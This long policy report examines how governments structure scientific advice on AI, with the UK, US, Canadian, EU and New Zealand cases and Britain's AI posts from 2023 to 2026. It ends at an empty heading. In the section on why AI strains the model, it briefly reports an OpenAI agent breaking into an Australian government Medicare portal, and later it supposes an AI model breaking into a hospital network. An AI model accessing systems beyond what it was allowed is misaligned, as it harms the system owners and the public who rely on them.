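# Government Chief Scientific Advisers on AI: Independence, Access to Information and Authority

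## What a government chief scientific adviser does, and who does it for AI

A chief scientific adviser is a senior expert whom a government, or one of its departments, appoints to advise it on science and technology. The adviser tells ministers what the evidence supports and how uncertain it is. Ministers make the decisions and are free to reject the advice. In the United Kingdom the most senior adviser is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), who advises the prime minister and the cabinet and heads the Government Office for Science. Dame Angela McLean, a mathematical modeller by academic background, has held the post since 2023. Canada, Ireland and New Zealand have had comparable posts. Governments now want the same kind of advice on artificial intelligence, and they mostly get it from people with other titles.

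### Origins

The British post grew out of a quarrel between two scientists. In 1935 Henry Tizard, a chemist, became chairman of an Air Ministry committee on air defence, which backed radar. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and a friend of Winston Churchill, joined the committee that year and fought the other members over its priorities until two of them resigned and the ministry re-formed it without him. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann entered government as his personal scientific adviser, and Tizard soon lost most of his influence. The two clashed again in 1942 over Lindemann's estimate of how much German housing British bombers could destroy. Tizard thought the figure was about five times too high, but the campaign went ahead. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* describes Lindemann as "a notably divisive figure across Whitehall".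 He owed his position to his friendship with Churchill, and scientists who interpreted the same figures differently had no comparable access to the prime minister.

A post for the whole of government came two decades later, with the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. Some sources date his appointment to 1964 and others to 1966. In 1964, when Harold Wilson's Labour government took office, Zuckerman began advising the whole government while remaining chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. In 1966 he left the defence post to become Wilson's full-time adviser at the centre of government. The Institute for Government uses the 1966 date. It also notes that the GCSA's post, unlike the chief medical officer's, has no basis in statute.

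### The job today

The UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, updated in March 2025, gives the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) two main tasks. The first is to give the prime minister and cabinet scientific advice, whether or not they ask for it. The second is to make sure the rest of government has effective ways to get it. The GCSA also leads the civil service's science and engineering profession, which has around 10,000 members, and co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, an independent board that advises the prime minister.

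The GCSA reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and, according to the Institute for Government, to the prime minister as well. In practice, the GCSA's access to the prime minister depends a good deal on events. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King, then GCSA, met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks. In a serious emergency, the government's crisis committee, COBR, can ask the GCSA to convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which brings together specialists from universities, industry and government to produce a single body of advice. No GCSA can be expert in everything that comes up, and John Beddington, GCSA from 2008 to 2013, called the role "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion".

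Most ministerial departments have their own chief scientific adviser. In May 2026 the government's list of the network, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, had 23 names besides the GCSA's, including advisers to the Treasury, the Met Office and the three devolved governments. These advisers typically rank as directors or directors general. Their central duty is "independent challenge", which means checking whether the science behind a policy is sound, and they can put their doubts directly to the Secretary of State. Under the guidance, an adviser who is worried about the department's own research should raise it first with the department's managers and then with the GCSA, both of whom are inside government.

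Many departmental advisers also manage money and staff. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records a January 2025 hearing at which Ministry of Defence witnesses said their chief scientific adviser manages a budget of about £500 million, some 15% of the ministry's investment in research and development. Lucy Chappell, the adviser at the health department, is also a director general with 370 staff in her three directorates and chief executive of the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main channel for the department's research money. Budgets of this size give advisers more influence than argument alone would, but also an interest of their own to defend.

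Advisers are usually distinguished scientists or engineers from outside government. Departments agreed in 2018 to advertise all these posts externally, and advisers normally stay for three to five years. *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026) says that Sharples was at the Department for Transport from July 2021 to October 2025. Many advisers come on secondment and keep a university job. John Edmunds, the present adviser at FCDO, the foreign ministry, is on secondment from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Chappell gives government 80% of her time and spends the rest as a professor of obstetrics. Tamsin Mather was covering half of the defence role for two days a week while the ministry recruited. She told the committee that this was one of the strengths of the system, because people who are not career civil servants bring an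 outside view.

Each departmental adviser answers to the department's permanent secretary or another manager within it, not to the GCSA. McLean told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they have only "a dotted line" to her. But she sits on the panels that appoint them, has a say in their objectives and meets them as a group every week. The committee's chair asked the witnesses about an older official description of the departmental adviser as a "licensed dissident". Chris Johnson, the adviser at the science department, said it made him slightly uncomfortable, and Mather said her ministry preferred "critical friend".

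### Independence, information access and authority

What the post allows an adviser to do matters more than whether the adviser is a dissident or a friend, and it depends on three properties: independence, information access and authority. Independence is the freedom to reach and state a scientific judgement without pressure from ministers, officials or companies. Information access is what an adviser can see, when, and by what right, both inside government and at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Authority is the effect that the adviser's view must have. In its weakest form, somebody must read the advice. In a stronger form, the minister must publish a response, and in the strongest, the advice must trigger some formal action.

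A post can have independence, access to information or authority without having the other two. Suppose a company is about to release a powerful new model and the government consults three people. A professor on secondment can write whatever she likes, but she has seen only the company's published report and nobody has to reply to her. An official has the full test results, but the minister's office edits his memo and may then ignore it. A party loyalist can veto any government use of the model, but has not seen the test results and is unwilling to oppose the minister.

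Few real posts have only one of these properties, but a post can be strong in one and weak in another. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser and an expert committee stopped a procurement called Morpheus on scientific grounds, because it was not going to deliver what the ministry needed. That is a fairly hard form of authority. Yet Mather, who began covering the same role on 1 October 2024, had not met a minister by the end of January, though she said she had not asked to. The adviser could stop Morpheus because of the post's place in the ministry's procurement process, and closeness to ministers had little to do with it. Elsewhere, British advisers have less authority. According to the guidance, the role draws its authority from "knowledge, the ability to convene respected authoritative groups, and personal standing". These give an adviser influence but oblige nobody to act,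 so a post that has only these has very little authority as defined here.

### Committees, testing institutes, czars and regulators

Outsiders can easily confuse the adviser's work with that of several other bodies. The most similar is the scientific advisory committee, a standing group of outside experts who meet regularly to advise a minister or department on a defined subject. Britain has more than 70 such committees and councils, on matters from drug misuse to emergencies. A committee gives a collective view on its own subject, whereas a chief scientific adviser is one person who works inside the department, can attend meetings where officials are settling a policy, and can raise subjects that nobody has referred to a committee. Departmental advisers also oversee how well their department's committees work.

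A testing institute produces evidence by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It publishes research and also works with the national security agencies, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. An adviser has no laboratory, but works out what test results mean for a decision on, say, hospitals or power stations, and how they compare with evidence from elsewhere.

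"Czar" (in Britain, usually "tsar") is a nickname for a political appointee whose job is to get a leader's programme carried out across government. Donald Trump, for example, chose the investor David Sacks as his AI and crypto czar in December 2024. Patrick Vallance's career shows how such a job differs from an adviser's. As GCSA from 2018 to 2023, he had a duty to give independent advice. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, made him chair of an AI Taskforce whose task, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), is to "deliver the Prime Minister's AI agenda". Vallance brings the same expertise to both jobs, and as chair he reports directly to the prime minister, which is better access than the GCSA formally has. But the chair of a delivery body has a stake in the policy's success, so he is the wrong person to ask whether the policy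 rests on good evidence.

Unlike all of these, a regulator has legal powers. It can demand documents, take a product off the market or prosecute, and those it regulates can challenge it in court. Regulators need scientific advice as much as ministers do. The Health and Safety Executive and the Food Standards Agency, which both enforce the law, each have a chief scientific adviser in the British network.

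### Who does it for AI

In the United Kingdom, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) shares the work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a prime minister's adviser on AI. Jade Leung was due to leave the adviser post at the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and Downing Street was still looking for an AI adviser in late October (EconoTimes, *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street*, 2026). In the United States, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on all science, including AI, while the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (first the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI), evaluates models. In the European Union, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office under the AI Act, the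 EU's main law on AI.

No government appears to have a post titled chief scientific adviser for AI, but this is confirmed only for Britain, where the *Chief Scientific Advisers* list has no such entry. The closest title elsewhere is probably the "lead scientific adviser" in the European Commission's 2024 plan for the AI Office. The closest British post by subject was Johnson's at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, because he specialises in machine learning for safety-critical systems. Burnham's government scrapped that department in July 2026 and moved its functions into an enlarged business department, according to pharmaphorum's *Chris McDonald replaces Vallance as UK science minister*.

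### Why AI strains the model

AI does not belong to any one department. McLean told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that asking departments how much they spend on AI was a bad question, comparing it to asking for their statistics budget, which nobody would do because that kind of analysis is part of everything. A network of advisers who each answer to their own department handles such a subject badly unless somebody at the centre takes it on.

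A harder difficulty is that a few companies hold the most important facts. For weather and climate, the British government has the Met Office, which gathers and analyses the data itself. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the developers know first and governments depend on being told. An Australian case from 2026 shows how long that can take. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, but the company didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and word took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A chief scientific adviser in Canberra, however independent,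 could have said nothing useful about the incident until OpenAI reported it.

The same gap exists for the models themselves. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the risks of frontier AI. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An adviser who relies on published research is therefore reading about older models.

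AI capabilities also change faster than governments appoint people. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is only one kind of task, and the trend may not last, because the AISI directors listed shortages of computing power and training data among the things that could slow progress. But if a doubling did take five months, the task length would double about seven times during an adviser's three-year term, growing more than a hundredfold. Under the guidance, departments start planning for an adviser's successor a year before the post falls vacant, and in that year alone the task length would double twice. At that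 rate, the research knowledge that wins a scientist the job would be out of date well before the term ended. Beddington's conduit is then the better model for an AI adviser, provided that the adviser gets a steady supply of current evidence from people who have seen the AI systems.

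## Giving the post a legal basis that outlasts a government

An AI adviser needs a steady supply of current evidence and a post that survives the next election. Whether the post survives depends partly on its legal form. The loosest form is a personal appointment, in which a leader asks somebody for advice, as Churchill asked Lindemann, and the next leader need not ask anyone. An administrative office has a name, staff and a budget, but it rests on an internal government decision. In countries such as Britain and Canada, ministers can also create a post by order in council, a formal order in the name of the Crown that usually needs no vote in parliament. Creating a post by statute does require a vote. A group of states can also write an advisory body into a treaty. The founders of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, did this in 1957 when they created a Scientific and Technical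 Committee, which the European Commission must consult on certain matters.

| Form | Who can create it | Who can starve it | Who can leave it vacant | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal appointment | The leader or minister who wants advice | The same person | The same person or a successor | The same person or a successor |
| Administrative office | The government, by internal decision | The government, through its budget | The minister who appoints | The government, by another internal decision |
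| Order in council | Ministers, by formal order | The government, through its budget | Ministers | Ministers, by a further order |
| Statute | The legislature | The government and the legislature, through the budget | Whoever appoints, and the legislature where it must confirm | The legislature, or the executive where another law allows it |
| Treaty-based body | The member states | Whoever sets the institution's budget | Whoever appoints the members | The member states, by changing the treaty |

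The post gets harder to abolish from the top of the table to the bottom. Underfunding it or leaving it vacant is about equally easy in every row, because even under a treaty someone must still appoint an adviser and pay for the staff.

### Washington, 1973

The United States has tried several of these forms. President Eisenhower appointed the first White House science adviser in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and gave him a President's Science Advisory Committee to chair. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* (1974), the committee's eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. The staggered terms kept some experienced members in place but did not protect the committee as a whole, because science advice to the president then existed at each president's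 discretion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) explains.

The adviser's staff had a firmer legal basis. In 1962 President Kennedy turned it into the Office of Science and Technology through a reorganization plan, a presidential proposal that took legal effect unless Congress objected in time.

The trouble under Nixon began with two expensive programmes, a supersonic airliner and an antiballistic missile system called Safeguard. *Tumult*, a chapter of Stever's memoirs (2002), describes how former committee members, consultants and past science advisers criticised the missile plan before Congress in 1969. They spoke as private citizens, but one senator remarked that he could not find a single former presidential adviser who wanted the system deployed. Nixon made it known that he relied on the Department of Defense for technical judgements.

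In the autumn of 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president, and learned that it was being abolished. As the physicist Luis Alvarez left the meeting, he told Guyford Stever, "We've been fired." Stever was then director of the National Science Foundation, the main federal agency for supporting pure science. Edward David, the science adviser, resigned on 3 January 1973. On 12 January George Shultz, the Treasury secretary, told Stever that the White House would also abolish the Office of Science and Technology and pass many of its functions to the foundation. Stever replied the next day that the government still needed something like the old committee, but was told that this would not happen.

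Nixon sent his plan to Congress on 26 January, to take effect on 1 July. The United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973) lists the office among the bodies to be abolished but leaves out the advisory committee, presumably because the committee had no legal existence. Congress had sixty days to object but did not. Stever was "close to shock" at how little comment the plan drew. One congressman told him he guessed a president could organise his White House as he liked.

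A part-time job replaced the office. Stever became science adviser while still running the foundation, and Ireland later adopted a similar arrangement when it merged its adviser's post with the headship of a research funder. Stever was to reach the president through Shultz, while military questions went to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. A former member of the committee told Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973) that the new arrangement might work better because Shultz was directly responsible for civilian research. After other scientists complained, the administration announced in July that Stever would have direct access to the president and could take up classified military questions.

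In his message to Congress, Nixon gave administrative reasons for closing the office and did not mention the missile system or the airliner. He praised the office's work and argued that the departments and the foundation had become capable enough to take it over. He also promised that closing the office and a separate council on aeronautics and space would save more than $2 million a year.

Stever thinks the missile quarrel mattered but calls it simplistic as a full explanation. The committee had built its reputation on national security, and the National Security Council's staff had since taken over much of that work. This left the science office with subjects such as food and the environment, on which scientists could seldom give the White House a clear answer. Two years later, Vice President Nelson Rockefeller gave some of the same reasons in a memo to President Ford, the White House's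 *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus in the Executive Office* (1975), but he was blunter about the politics. He wrote that the office had become a "special pleader" for scientists and often the president's critic instead of his adviser. The memo is good evidence that this criticism counted against the advisers, but Rockefeller wrote it after the event and under another president, so we can't tell from it how much weight Nixon gave the criticism.

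### The statute of 1976

Ford told Stever within days of taking office in August 1974 that he wanted the science office back, this time by act of Congress. Rockefeller's memo set out three options. A council of three advisers would cost $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and an office under one director $1 million to $1.5 million. A single adviser with up to three assistants would cost at most $200,000, and Ford could appoint one without asking Congress, but Rockefeller doubted that one person could cover the whole field. One argument he listed against the statutory office was that it would take an act of Congress to create it "(and, of course, to undo)", though Ford wanted a statute because it would be hard to undo.

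Congress took almost two years. The Senate first voted for a three-person council. Late in 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a stronger arrangement that would have given a scientific adviser real authority. The director would have determined funding levels and priorities for federal research programmes, and the president would have had to give reasons for rejecting the director's recommendations. The administration objected, other senators pressed Kennedy to give way, and the provision did not advance.

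The act that Ford signed on 11 May 1976 created the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under the act, the office is to "serve as a source of scientific and technological analysis and judgment for the President" (quoted in Blevins (2023), *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*). The act does not ensure that presidents consult the office, but it has kept the office in being for fifty years, including under presidents who had little use for it.

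Part of the 1976 settlement lasted less than two years. The act had also established a President's Committee on Science and Technology, which President Carter abolished with effect from 26 February 1978, as CustomsMobile's *Abolition of President's Committee on Science and Technology; Transfer of Functions* records. He used a reorganization plan, as Nixon had. Abolishing a body created by statute normally requires Congress to pass a new law, but a reorganization plan could abolish one if Congress did nothing. The president's power to submit such plans lapsed in 1984, but anyone drafting a statute for an AI adviser should check the country's existing law for similar shortcuts that a government in a hurry could use.

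### Ottawa, 2008

The post of Canada's first national science adviser had no basis in statute, so the government could remove him without a vote. Paul Martin's Liberal government appointed the chemist Arthur Carty to the post in 2004. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006, moved Carty's office from the centre of government to the industry department, and closed it in March 2008. Their stated reason was that the Science, Technology and Innovation Council, which they had set up in 2007, would now provide the advice.

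No public quarrel on the scale of the missile dispute preceded the closure. Many Canadian scientists took the closure as a sign of hostility to science. That reading became more popular after later complaints that the government was keeping federal scientists from speaking to the press, but it remains an inference. The office's move to the industry department is on record and may be a better warning sign than any statement of motive, because fewer people will notice when an office closes if it has already lost its place near the prime minister.

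Canada then went nine years without such an adviser. In September 2017 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government created the new post of chief science adviser and appointed Mona Nemer, a specialist in the genetics of heart disease. Her mandate included advising on how federal scientists could speak freely about their work, and her annual reports are public. The government has reappointed her three times, and her present term ends in September 2027. The post has outlasted Trudeau's time as prime minister, but his successor, Mark Carney, is also a Liberal, so it has not yet gone through a change of governing party like the one that preceded the end of Carty's post.

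### Brussels, 2014

In 2009, José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, promised to appoint a chief scientific adviser. Two years later he appointed Anne Glover, a molecular biologist who had been Scotland's first chief scientific adviser, and she began work in early 2012. Officials and some member states had opposed the idea, and Science|Business' *Juncker axes EU chief science adviser role* reported that Barroso ended up giving her the title but little budget or authority.

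Glover gave a similar account in a talk in Auckland in August 2014. She described having too few staff and too little money, according to Nature's summary of the talk in *European Commission scraps chief scientific adviser post* (2014). She told the same audience that she had the independence she needed but "was often excluded from the essential information", a remark quoted in The Independent's *Researchers attack Brussels for ousting top scientific adviser Professor Anne Glover*. After leaving, she said in Times Higher Education's *Anne Glover criticises 'push back' in Brussels role* (2015) that colleagues had wondered whether the new adviser would interfere with their work.

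Her fullest account is an interview with Paquay (2015), *I strongly support NGOs' call for more transparency*. She said her biggest difficulty was feeling separate from all the Commission's procedures, including impact assessment, in which officials estimate the effects of a proposed law. She also wanted to publish her formal advice to Barroso but could not. She had independence, but little access to information and almost no authority. According to Nature, she said officials in Brussels were keener on scientific advice than she had expected.

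In May 2014 the employers' federation BusinessEurope asked Barroso for a stronger adviser. On 22 July, in Glover's last summer in the post, nine health, environment and campaign groups asked his successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap it. Their letter, *The position of Chief Scientific Advisor to the President of the European Commission* (Muilerman, Then and colleagues, 2014), objected that the post concentrated too much influence in one person and that outsiders could not find out what Glover had advised. The groups also accused her of presenting one side of the debate on genetically modified crops, because she had repeatedly told journalists that there was a scientific consensus on their safety. In a second letter, published by Testbiotech (2014) on 19 August, they said they had wanted a debate about how scientific advice should be structured. Many scientists wrote to Juncker in Glover's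 defence.

In July Juncker had told a British member of the European Parliament that he would keep the post. In September Glover sent him a briefing on the job and told him that she would not seek to continue in it, but he did not reply. Her mandate ended with Barroso's on 31 October. On 5 November Juncker announced that he was turning the bureau of policy advisers she belonged to into a new strategy centre. On 11 November the Commission told her by email that it had repealed the decisions behind the old bureau and that her function had therefore ceased to exist.

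There are at least two possible explanations for this. The campaign over genetically modified crops may have worked, which would fit the timing, since Juncker stopped defending the post after the letters arrived. Or Juncker, as the new president, may have reorganised his advisers and not cared enough about Glover to save her post. In Research Professional News' *Commission bids Glover a silent farewell* (2014), a Commission spokeswoman said the post had "simply expired". James Wilsdon, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, blamed indifference and a busy president, and saw no evidence of an anti-science agenda.

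Juncker also discontinued Barroso's Science and Technology Advisory Council. EUobserver's *Juncker commission leaves scientific advisers in the dark* reported that its members were still waiting for an explanation four months into his term. Ending the council too favours the second explanation, because the campaigners objected to Glover and her post and had little quarrel with the council. Glover told Paquay that the post had always been temporary and that she did not feel badly treated, though she was surprised that Juncker didn't want to hear from the person who had done the job. The campaign may still have made it easier for him to let the post lapse. He did not have to say publicly which reason applied, because the post would end unless he renewed it.

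The replacement arrived a year later. Juncker asked his research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, for options, and European Commission staff proposed a group of advisers in *Strengthening Evidence Based Policy Making through Scientific Advice* (2015). Moedas announced the group's first seven members on 10 November 2015. According to EuChemS's *New European Scientific Advice Mechanism* (2015), the Commission also gave European academies and learned societies a grant of six million euros.

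The European Commission's decision *on the setting up of the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors* (2015), as amended up to 2023, sets rules for the group that seem designed to avoid several of Glover's problems. The group has five to seven members and can keep working if one or two leave. An independent committee helps draw up the shortlist, which then serves as a reserve list for vacancies. Members serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and the group must publish its agendas and minutes, with some exceptions.

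The group still rests only on a Commission decision, which a future Commission could quickly repeal. Unlike Glover's post, which did not survive its first change of president, the group survived the change in 2019, and ERA Portal Austria's *Scientific Advice Mechanism* had an entry on the system dated April 2026.

### Leaving the chair empty

A government that does not want an adviser can leave the post vacant when the current term ends, without abolishing it. This requires no announcement, so no particular event prompts people to protest.

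The American statute didn't prevent this. President Trump took office in January 2017 but didn't choose a director for the Office of Science and Technology Policy until the summer of 2018, and the Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier in January 2019. For nearly two years the office existed in law, with staff and a budget, but had no director. The law also provides for up to four associate directors, whom the Senate must confirm. AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* noted during President Biden's term that he had named none, which the words "up to four" allow. The Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* includes an option for Congress to fix the number, although that would not make a president nominate anyone.

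New Zealand created the post of prime minister's chief science adviser in 2009. Its legal form was initially unusual, with the first holder, Peter Gluckman, serving as the only member of a ministerial advisory committee. When his successor, Juliet Gerrard, finished in June 2024, the government did not name a replacement. A forum of departmental science advisers continued to meet, but the prime minister had no chief science adviser for 310 days, until the government announced John Roche's appointment in May 2025. Roche also became deputy chair of a new council that advises on science funding, with a focus on economic benefits.

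The American vacancy lasted more than twice as long as New Zealand's, although the American post had a statute behind it. Two cases are too few to show which countries fill posts faster. Motives are also harder to establish for vacancies than for abolitions, because a slow search and a deliberate freeze look the same from outside. But the remedy need not depend on motive. The law can set a deadline for naming a successor, let the outgoing adviser stay until the successor arrives, or give a deputy the adviser's full rights while the post is empty. It can also require the minister to explain a long vacancy to parliament. These measures don't guarantee a good appointment, but they prevent a government from quietly leaving the post empty.

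### Which form to choose

A statute mainly makes abolishing the post slower and more public. A government that wants to repeal one must normally introduce a bill, give its reasons and win a vote, so the adviser's supporters have time to object and know where to direct their objections. Neither Harper nor Juncker had to do any of this. A statute can also keep the office's staff and files together through a vacancy, so that a new adviser doesn't have to start from nothing, and it can grant rights that ministers would be unlikely to volunteer, such as access to documents. It does not by itself settle when a government may dismiss the adviser.

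A statutory post takes longer to create and is harder to change. Ford wanted a statutory office from his first week and signed the act twenty-one months later, a long wait in a field that moves as fast as AI. The Commission replaced Glover within a year by its own decision. AISI has changed its name once and CAISSI twice, without waiting for a legislature. Whether that shows useful flexibility or weakness depends on the merits of the changes, but a statute that defined the subject of AI advice in 2023 terms would probably seem odd by now.

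The sensible compromise is to legislate for what should not change: that the post exists, who appoints the adviser and by when, how long the term is, and what the adviser may see and publish. The adviser's subjects and methods can stay in rules that ministers may amend in public. A government in a hurry can appoint somebody first and legislate afterwards. Bills to put CAISSI in statute would similarly give a legal basis to a body that already exists.

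A post can last without a basis in statute. Britain's GCSA has done so for sixty years, most likely because too much of the government's work depends on the post, from the emergency science group to the appointment of departmental advisers, for a prime minister to drop it without inconvenience. Glover similarly advised her successors to build scientific advice into the procedures that officials already have to follow. An AI adviser who had to sign off before a department bought a high-risk system would be harder to forget than one who wrote an annual report.

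Having several members does not protect an advisory body from a leader who has lost interest in it either. Nixon dismissed eighteen advisers, and Barroso's council ended as Glover's post did. A group copes better with smaller shocks, because it can carry on when a member resigns or a term expires, and critics find it harder to discredit the whole body over one person's remarks about a controversial crop. But a group is slower: the Commission's advisers meet four to six times a year, ordinary members work at most forty days, and the research commissioner formulates their questions. In an emergency, such as an AI model breaking into a hospital network, a president needs an individual adviser to call immediately.

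For AI, then, there is a good case for having both a full-time adviser and a group whose members serve overlapping terms and can supply an acting replacement. The two should rest on separate legal instruments, because in 1973 and again in 2014 the adviser and the committee disappeared together, leaving nobody inside whose job was to tell the president what he had lost.

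## Choosing where the post sits and who fills it

A secure post can still be in the wrong part of government. An adviser who works beside the head of government learns of decisions early and can speak before ministers make them, but is also easily drawn into carrying out the government's programme. One who works further away is freer to criticise but more likely to learn of decisions only once they are public.

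### Near the prime minister or at a distance

The best argument for placing the adviser close to the leader is that advice is most useful before a minister has publicly committed to a policy, and usually only a few people near the top know when that is about to happen. Closeness also gives the adviser some of the leader's authority. A department that is slow to hand over data, or a developer reluctant to discuss a worrying test, will find it harder to put off someone with direct access to the prime minister.

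In November 2026, scientific advice on AI got an unusually strong response in Britain. The day after AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter on frontier AI, he read a committee of MPs its main warning, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked AISI to publish the letter, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

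However, the letter came just after a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. By then he had been prime minister for four months, and he had announced AISI's move into the centre of government in his first days. Being close to the prime minister got AISI a quick hearing once he wanted to listen, but it doesn't seem to have prompted his interest.

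The argument for distance is that closeness can make an adviser less independent. People who help to design a programme, defend it in meetings and share the credit find it hard to report that it isn't working, even if they are honest. The leader also sets the questions, so an adviser who spends the week on how hospitals can adopt AI faster may never ask whether a particular system is ready for hospitals. And because most conversations between a leader and a close adviser stay private, outsiders can't tell whether a silent adviser found no problem or chose not to mention one.

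Both arguments are sound, but they concern different features of the job. An adviser gains access through the right to meet the leader and read the papers, and is enlisted mostly through duties, such as meeting targets and closing deals. A government can grant the access without the duties, and the GCSA's post comes fairly close to this. Most of the AI posts that Britain has created near the prime minister have come with both access and duties.

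### Britain's AI posts, 2023 to 2026

Matt Clifford helped to set up much of the British government's work on AI, including the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, and the 2023 AI safety summit, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. He later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI to raise growth, and was AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, until July 2025. Throughout, he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. Clifford knew the subject and had direct access to the prime minister. But he was badly placed to tell Starmer that a plan he had written himself was mistaken, so Starmer would have needed somebody else for that.

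AISI was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, one step further from the prime minister, but ministers could still direct its work. When the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025, he also set its priorities. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others in his department. He had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed, and had launched a team inside it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. His priorities were defensible, and nothing in the letter suggests that he interfered with a test result. Still, he could choose the institute's name, its subjects and one of its teams without asking anyone outside government.

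Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and remained AISI's chief technology officer. She divided her time between Downing Street and AISI and reported directly to both the prime minister and the science secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). This arrangement was excellent for access to information, because the person who ran the technical work could report its results directly to the prime minister.

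It was weaker on independence. Leung answered to two politicians, and the announcement emphasised growth and the benefits of AI without mentioning any duty to challenge policy. She also had to advise the prime minister on the findings of an institute she helped to run. When she left the post a year later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her in the Cabinet Office announcement for building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas that the government sets aside for data centres. The last two are achievements of a negotiator and a programme manager rather than an adviser. She may also have given frank and unwelcome advice, which ministers seldom mention in press releases.

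When Burnham abolished the science department in July 2026, he moved AI to the centre of government. A government fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, describes a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The new office also contains an AI Taskforce, which a prime ministerial adviser on AI supports. Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister, but the Taskforce itself reports to the Cabinet Secretary and to Narayan, according to the Cabinet Office. Narayan attends cabinet and leads the Taskforce politically. Ollie Ilott, an official, took charge of the Taskforce as director general in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

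The Taskforce is meant to transform public services, promote growth and spread AI through the public sector. Its model is the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, through which Vallance became well known outside science. Hardly anyone in government disputed that body's goal of getting vaccines quickly. But with AI, a ministry often most needs scientific advice on whether to adopt a given system at all, and a delivery body is badly placed to give that advice.

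Most critics of the reorganisation had other worries. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Heloise Dunlop argued that moving AI to the centre of government would not necessarily speed up its adoption. The Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services, had struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office. The reorganisation moved it to the culture department, where the AI minister does not work. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the announcement, MPs had still not seen a detailed statement of what abolishing DSIT would mean in practice.

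Raconteur reported that Clifford called the abolition "a big mistake" and that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. If AISI lost its testers, it could offer little advice. Hogarth's warning is also a small piece of evidence for AISI's independence, since he evidently felt free to criticise the prime minister's first big decision in public.

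On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would leave her two full-time jobs for personal reasons and become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce. She would also have a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The Taskforce gains somebody who knows the risks well. But if AISI's tests ever count against a Taskforce project, Leung will hold a post in both the body that ran the tests and the one running the project.

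In October, EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, reported that the brief for her successor as the prime minister's adviser covers AI's effect on work, frontier AI and the use of AI in public services, and that the post would sit in Downing Street's policy unit, which develops the prime minister's own policies. An adviser that close to Burnham can be very useful to him, but he should not count the appointment as a source of independent advice.

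### What the official documents leave open about AISI

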